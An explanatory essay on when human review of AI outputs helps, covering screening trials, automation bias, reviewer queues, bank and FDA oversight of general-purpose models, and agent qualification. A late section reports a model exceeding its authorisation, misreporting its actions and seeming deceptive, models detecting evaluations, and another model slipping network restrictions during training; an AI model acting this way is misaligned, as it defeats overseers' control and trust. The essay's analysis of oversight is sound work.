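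The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In two experiments with the same set-up, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and one on identifying birds, an AI alone was right 73% of the time. People judging the reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

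This evidence is mainly about advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made every decision, whereas under deferral the model decides most cases and the person never sees them. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether deferral works better than advice.

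The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave participants one session, about 30 cases and no information about which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Studies with feedback averaged 0.12 and those without it −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers: 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The difference is still a reason to tell reviewers how their cases turned out, though in breast screening that may take years to find out.

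Newer results should be compared with the AI alone as well as with unaided people. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without. But *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can achieve such a gain by simply copying a more accurate AI, so it is unclear what they add. In the face-matching studies reviewed by *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI help never outperformed the AI alone.

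### A risk score that sets the number of readers

Breast screening has the best evidence from real patients. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

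*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

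This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole but weaker evidence for deferral, because a radiologist read every examination and the model never cleared anyone alone. The trial also can't separate the benefit of moving second readers to high-risk images from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. It found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but only about 0.2 fewer between rounds. Some of the other cancers might have been found at the next round or never caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

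A software update can change what the score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the software, including the one used in MASAI. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A service that updated the software but kept the same rule would send a different set of women to two readers. Neither version gave a 10 to more than about 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the women with these cancers would therefore have had a single reader, because extra review goes to images the model scores as suspicious, not those it wrongly scores as normal.

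### When the cases are hard for everyone

In the opening example, the model was wrong on 30 of the 100 deferred cases and the reviewer on 35. Suppose both were wrong on 25 of the cases, perhaps because the images were blurred. The reviewer would then correct five of the model's mistakes and add ten new ones. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get only five more cases right than the model alone.

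Reviewers help most when they have something the model lacks, such as a second type of scan, the patient's history or a chance to ask her a question. A slightly better reviewer would help little. If the image is blurred, the best fallback is probably to take another photograph.

People and models sometimes make mistakes on different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early liver fibrosis. By dividing patients between them, the system reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74–92%. A hospital can find out whether its own radiologists and model differ in this way only by comparing them on the same cases.

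### When reviewers follow the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real systems are wrong far less often and real patients might make readers more careful, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic. The results still show that experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

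People can also overlook problems because an AI didn't flag them. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This was a small test with an unusually large number of AI errors. Training may not fully protect people from AI errors. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

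Copying reduces the benefit of review without reducing its cost. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right on 80% of deferred cases, and the model on 70%. If she adopts the model's answer in a random 60% of them, her accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 74\%$$

so the gain per 100 reviews falls from ten correct answers to four. An institution can avoid this by hiding the model's answer until she has recorded her own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish-led study, ScreenTrustCAD, that kept the two apart in this way. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them. Hiding the answer has a price, because it also hides the marks that may have helped radiologists in MASAI.

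### When people lose practice or have no time

A reviewer who was good enough when the system was introduced may not stay good enough. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or season could account for some of the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a clinic that switches off its AI when the inputs change may find that its doctors miss more growths than they did before the AI was introduced.

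If a model handles 90% of cases and defers the rest, reviewers see a tenth as many, and almost all of those are unusual. They may gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary image looks like. A hospital could prevent this by mixing some routine cases into their work, but that would use up part of the time the model saved.

Drivers who take over from an automated car also need time to respond. In simulator experiments, people typically needed several seconds to take back control after a warning, and longer if they were reading or watching something. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 240 metres in eight seconds. A driver can also have both hands on the wheel before she understands why the car handed over control. A long warning solves much of this when the car is approaching the end of a mapped motorway, but the car can't give one for a strange object it has only just detected. In that case,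 a safe stop is a better fallback than handing over to the driver.

### When the queue grows sixfold

As with the sepsis alerts and the robotaxis, a shift in inputs can send people the most work when the model is least reliable. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a day and normally defers 10% of them. If a shift raises that to 60%, reviewers receive 600 cases a day instead of 100. At five minutes each, the daily work grows from about eight hours to 50. A team that can review 150 cases a day would have a backlog of 2,250 after five days.

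A team that has time to review only 150 of the day's 600 deferred cases carefully might speed up to cover them all. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the deferred cases and careful reviewers are right on 85%. Reviewing 150 carefully and accepting the model's answer on the rest would add about 38 correct answers a day. Rushing through all 600 would add more only if the reviewers were still right on over 66%. A team large enough to review all 600 carefully would add 150.

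Hiring more reviewers in advance may not be possible. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes programmes that already lack radiologists and expect more work as they invite more age groups. These programmes have the most to gain from a model that reads most images alone, but their staff shortage also makes a surge in deferred cases harder to handle.

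### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 such documents and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this effectively. In his reading of the evidence, people can't do it reliably. He argues that the policies then do harm, because they make it acceptable for an agency to adopt a tool that would otherwise have faced more scrutiny. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its decision.

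Well-designed human review worked in the MASAI breast-screening trial, where a person reviewed every case, and screening found more cancers with less work. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, so an agency that must keep its officials may still make better decisions by giving them a good algorithm.

Both points are fair, but they don't transfer easily to the courts and welfare offices that concern Green. The Swedish radiologists were specialists looking for something that later tests could confirm, and researchers measured what happened to their patients. A welfare officer often has no later test to learn from, and may have only a few minutes per file. Green also doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He wants an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works,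 and then to get public approval. MASAI is close to a model of the first requirement, so its success supports his proposal at least as much as it answers his criticism.

### What to measure before relying on review

An institution should first have reviewers judge a sample of deferred cases without seeing the model's answers, and compare both with the truth. In the opening example, exactly one of the two was right in 15 of every 100 deferred cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference between them, at the usual 5% significance level, the institution would need about

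$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 - 0.05^2}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 470$$

deferred cases. At 100 a day that is one working week of reviews, plus however long the true answers take to arrive. Repeating the test with the model's answers visible would show how far reviewers follow it. The sample should include cases from the new scanner or new population, because success on familiar uncertain cases doesn't guarantee success on these.

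The institution should then test the whole arrangement on cases that nobody used to design it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Working alone, two agents had almost the same accuracy on audits of hospital records, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human review, the first needed people to check 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day, the first would need 96 more reviews daily, a difference that could not be inferred from the accuracy figures alone. The researchers work at Scale AI, and their example covers one kind of task, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

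Once the system is running, it is easy to count how often reviewers overrule the model. Sánchez suggests this rate as a possible safety indicator, along with regular tests of clinicians working without AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated either. A low rate can mean that the model is good or that reviewers have stopped checking. The rate is easier to interpret on deferred cases. If the model is wrong on 30% of them and reviewers overrule it on only 2%, they are missing at least 28 of every 30 errors.

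El Arab and colleagues found automation bias and extra workload among the problems reported with clinical AI after development, so it also makes sense for the hospital to rehearse a day with far more cases than usual. It could send its reviewers 600 old cases with known answers instead of the usual 100, while other staff handle the real ones, and record how many they finish and how many they get right. If accuracy drops sharply after the first 200, the hospital knows how long a queue it can allow before it suspends the model.

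## How can limits be set for general-purpose models?

A hospital can rehearse a busy day with 600 old scans because its model does one job and the old scans resemble the new ones. Staff at a bank that buys access to a large language model might use it in one morning to summarise a complaint, check a spreadsheet and draft a letter to a widow about her husband's account. The developer didn't train the model specifically for any of these tasks, and the bank has no list of what its staff will use it for next.

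### A boundary nobody can draw

Most methods for detecting or correcting a shift compare new inputs with the training data. A density ratio needs $P_{train}(x)$, and a Mahalanobis distance needs the average and spread of the training features. Developers train large language models on trillions of words and disclose little about most of that text, so the bank can't calculate either.

Access to the training data would be of limited help, because how unusual a request's wording is is a poor guide to whether the model can do the task. "What does this bank charge for an overdraft?" is ordinary English, and the training data probably contain thousands of similar questions, but the model's answer will be wrong if the bank changed its fee last week and the model can't look it up. A request for a Latin poem about overdrafts is far more unusual, yet the model may handle it well.

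Rarity in the training data does cause errors, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The bank can't count how often a fact appeared in the training text, so it can't tell which of its questions involve facts that rare.

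An operational design domain is just as hard to write for a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA worries that devices built on such models accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar ones. A shuttle can check a limit on rain by measuring it, but a chatbot restricted to billing questions has to work out whether a customer who can't pay because she has just lost her job is asking about billing.

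The model may also change over time. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Customers can often choose a specific version, but providers eventually retire old ones. A company that built a product on the model may also change the product's instructions or filters without telling users.

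### What institutions limit instead

When a general-purpose model has no boundary on its inputs, an institution can still limit its tasks (drafting replies to complaints, but not deciding the complaints), the consequences of its use (nothing that affects whether a customer gets a loan) or its actions (reading an account, but not moving money out of it). The institution can also test the model on a sample of its own cases and permit only the uses in which the model does well enough. Most institutions combine several of these methods.

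A limit on actions can cap the harm without any assumption about the inputs. Suppose the bank lets an AI agent refund disputed card charges, with a maximum of 200 refunds a day and $100 each. If $N$ is the number of refunds and $L$ the largest possible loss on each, then in dollars

$$\text{daily loss} \leq N L = 200 \times 100 = 20{,}000$$

If 2% of full-sized refunds are wrong, the bank loses $400 a day. If a new kind of fraud makes every refund wrong, it loses $20,000 a day until somebody notices. The bank can work out the larger figure without any labelled cases.

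The cap limits only the harm done through the refund system. An agent that can read accounts and send emails could still send one customer's statement to another. The payment software also has to enforce the cap, because the bank is uncertain whether the model would follow an instruction not to exceed $100.

### American banks after the exclusion

SR 26-2, the federal guidance for banks on managing conventional models, excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC and the other two regulators behind the guidance planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

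The exclusion does not ban such models or exempt banks from other laws. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. The objection seems right, since a bank could have thorough checks on a simple model that predicts defaults and none on an agent that moves money.

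In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that bank supervisors' main concern was AI doing or accessing more than it is meant to, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, supervisors were also asking how banks approve AI agents' actions and how they could shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

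The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how examiners may consider whether an action can be reversed, how much harm it could do, and what the system is allowed to do on its own. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework mentions limits on how fast an agent can act, tested fallbacks, and reviewers with enough time and authority to stop the agent.

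These questions are a better starting point than asking whether an input resembles the training data, because a bank can answer them. But the framework creates no new requirements, and its four risk tiers are only illustrations, with no fixed controls. Two examiners could disagree about whether the same refund agent needs a person to approve each payment.

Banks may also struggle to list the models they depend on. A bank might buy complaint-handling software from a company that rents a language model from another company the bank has no contract with. The bank remains accountable if that model changes, but it may first hear about the change from its customers.

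### Examining a medical model like a clinician

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI. That was still the case when a government spokesperson answered questions from MedTech Dive after August, by which time the total had passed 1,500.

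Several products have "breakthrough" status, including two that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, this status helps with development and review but doesn't permit sale. The latest announcement of such a designation is *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), from late November.

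In August the FDA published a discussion paper on what it might require. The agency would judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Because developers can't test every possible input, they would first test a device's general competence, including its medical knowledge, safety and communication. They would then confirm that it works in clinical conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomised trial.

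The FDA based the idea on how doctors qualify, by passing exams and then practicing under supervision. A good exam result, like a passed driving test, is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Clinical confirmation reduces this problem, but mainly for the kinds of patients it includes.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would get useful devices to patients sooner, but it depends on fast monitoring. The hospital group described earlier needed about 390 labelled scans to notice that serious errors had doubled. A drafted report can contain a dozen claims about a patient, so checking 390 reports would take much longer.

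The agency also wants to know how manufacturers would detect changes to a model they rent. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information, which a device manufacturer could cite in its application. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device works.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed in October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

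### Government offices and developers' terms

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets extra conditions on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a person oversees the decision. The same chatbot could therefore face the extra conditions when it summarises disability claims but not when it summarises staff meetings.

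For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements. An agency that can't inspect a model or its training data can test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers. Small pilots can be exempt, and senior officials can waive a requirement if, for example, it would seriously impede critical work.

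The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency must decide what result counts as passing. The term "principal basis" is also open to interpretation. An official who reads only the chatbot's summary of a 90-page disability file could say that she made the decision herself, even though almost everything she knew about the case came from the summary.

Developers add their own conditions on use. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review outputs in areas such as law, medicine, insurance and employment before they reach consumers. Consumers must also be told that AI was involved. These requirements don't cover dealings between businesses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine without human review. It also forbids tailored legal or medical advice without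 appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

These conditions depend on the use, so they can apply to tasks that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to enforce. A developer may see a request to rank job applicants, but it can't see whether a recruiter read the applications afterwards or just invited the top five. The conditions also don't set a minimum accuracy for the model or the reviewer.

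### Do language models know when to abstain?

A language model could help set its own limits by declining questions it can't answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets and includes many questions without a proper answer. Some of these questions concern unknown facts or rest on a false premise. Others leave out information needed for the answer, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining.

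Across 20 models, size made little difference to how often a model abstained on unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention on these questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves answers. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't fix the underlying problem. All of these models are more than a year old, so the exact figures probably don't describe current ones.

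Scoring may explain part of this behaviour. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $k$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The question would state the penalty $k$ for a wrong answer, so the model could adjust. With $k = 0$, the model should always guess. With $k = 3$, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

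OpenAI, where Kalai works, published an example using short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. A newer small model was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

A bank could use such a penalty in its own tests even if public benchmarks don't. Better scoring makes abstaining worthwhile, but the model must still identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues measured this ability in 16 more recent systems, which audited hospital records and stated their confidence in each verdict. Their ranking scores for telling right verdicts from wrong ones were between 0.56 and 0.71. The Columbia River model scored 0.87 using its own confidence, though on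 an easier task.

No system was right more than 84% of the time, even on the half of cases where it was most confident. Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so a hospital can't use confidence to tell those cases apart. More accurate systems had confidence scores that were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a hospital can't assume that an accurate model's confidence scores will be useful.

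### Qualifying an agent for one job

Chatrath and colleagues' READY method replaces the missing training distribution with a sample of the deployer's own cases. The deployer, such as a hospital, first defines the job and what counts as success. In one audit, an agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The hospital can count a correct verdict as a failure if the agent skipped a required step, such as checking whether the patient was already on dialysis.

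The agent then audits the cases, and a person would review those with confidence below a threshold. If $c$ is the share the agent handles alone, $a$ its accuracy on those and $h$ the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The hospital uses half of the cases to find the cheapest threshold that exceeds its target by a safety margin. It then tests that threshold on the other half without changing it. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on $R$ reaches the target.

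In the experiment, each half had 375 cases, the target was 76%, and the margin was five points. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 70.4% of cases alone and was right on about 84% of them. If reviewers are right on 90% of the rest, its $R$ is 85.6%, with a lower bound of 82.6%, so the model qualified. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to review and had an $R$ of 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro technically qualified, but only by sending every case to a person.

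Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen with the margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A hospital that picks a threshold that only just met the target on old cases can expect it to miss the target on new ones about half the time.

The 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, because no one reviewed the cases. READY therefore calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 it is 67.7%, so the system would qualify even if reviewers did much worse than assumed on hard cases. For GPT-5.6 Luna it is 89.0%, so its qualification depends on reviewers being almost as accurate as assumed.

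The assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate also explains why every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people at a target of 85%. The five-point margin raised that target to 90%, so the hospital could reach it only by having people review almost everything. With more accurate reviewers, or a larger sample that needed less margin, the agents might have handled many more cases.

A target of 76% is low for a clinical audit, and these were retrospective cases from a single kind of job. The procedure is still useful because it shows when a result no longer holds. If the hospital changes only its target, it can recalculate from the saved runs. If the provider changes the model, or the hospital gives the agent a new tool or a different group of patients, the agent has to do the cases again. The hospital can reuse the experts' verdicts on old cases as long as the task and its standards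 haven't changed, so requalifying after a model update should take less work than the first test.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do longer tasks with less help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done, and it appeared more deceptive than its predecessor.

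Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. That persistence is useful when the model is fixing a program that won't compile, but dangerous when it lacks permission to go on.

A hypothetical new agent completes 80% of tasks instead of 70%, but exceeds its authority in 0.5% of tasks instead of 0.1%. Over a million tasks, that means 100,000 more completed tasks and 4,000 more violations. The release is worthwhile only if the average violation does less harm than the benefit of 25 completed tasks. That might be true if most violations mean editing the wrong file, but not if a few mean breaking into another company's systems.

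OpenAI also had to judge how its test results would carry over to real use, a problem of distribution shift. Suppose half of the test tasks offer a forbidden shortcut and the model takes it in 4% of those, so it exceeds its scope in 2% of tests. If only 1% of users' tasks offer such a shortcut and the model behaves the same way, it will exceed its scope in 0.04% of users' tasks, or 400 times per million. But OpenAI can only estimate that 1% from how people use older models, and users may well give a more capable agent harder tasks and wider permissions.

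A model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave language models a mixture of test material and real conversations. The best model had a ranking score of 0.83 for telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Finding violations in tests is therefore a stronger reason to delay a release than finding none is to go ahead.

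OpenAI could perhaps have released the model with fewer tools, but technical limits can also fail. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, meant to work offline during training, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about another two and a half hours.

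The decision to hold back Astra seems reasonable on this evidence, but outsiders can't check it properly. Jain's published remarks include no violation rate or threshold. A bank deciding whether to use the next version would want to know both, and whether the tests involved anything like its own refund system.

### The case for broad permission

Narrow limits can remove much of the benefit of a general-purpose model, which is that people can use it for things nobody planned. Suppose a bank's staff find 1,000 small uses, most of them probably harmless, that each save ten hours a year. If approving a use takes 40 hours of analysis, nobody will apply, and the bank loses 10,000 hours of savings a year.

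The same thing can happen to a whole industry. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises medical device firms, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Patients may not wait, and nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study reported using one for mental health. For some of them, the alternative to an unauthorised therapy device is a general chatbot that nobody has tested as therapy.

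The FDA has started a pilot that lets some companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Such a pilot can produce evidence that no laboratory test could, but the first patients bear the risk.

These are good arguments against approving every task separately, but they don't support giving a model every permission. The bank could let staff use the model for any drafting or analysis if they know the subject well enough to check the result, as long as the model can't send messages, move money or open customer records. That single approval would cover most of the 1,000 small uses. The refund agent would still need its own test and cap.

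Broad permission for the model to draft letters depends on people still checking the drafts. The bank can count how many letters go out unedited, but a high share is as hard to interpret as a low rate of staff overruling the model. Someone would also need to check a sample of the unedited letters against the customers' files before the bank treats the model as a drafting aid for another year.
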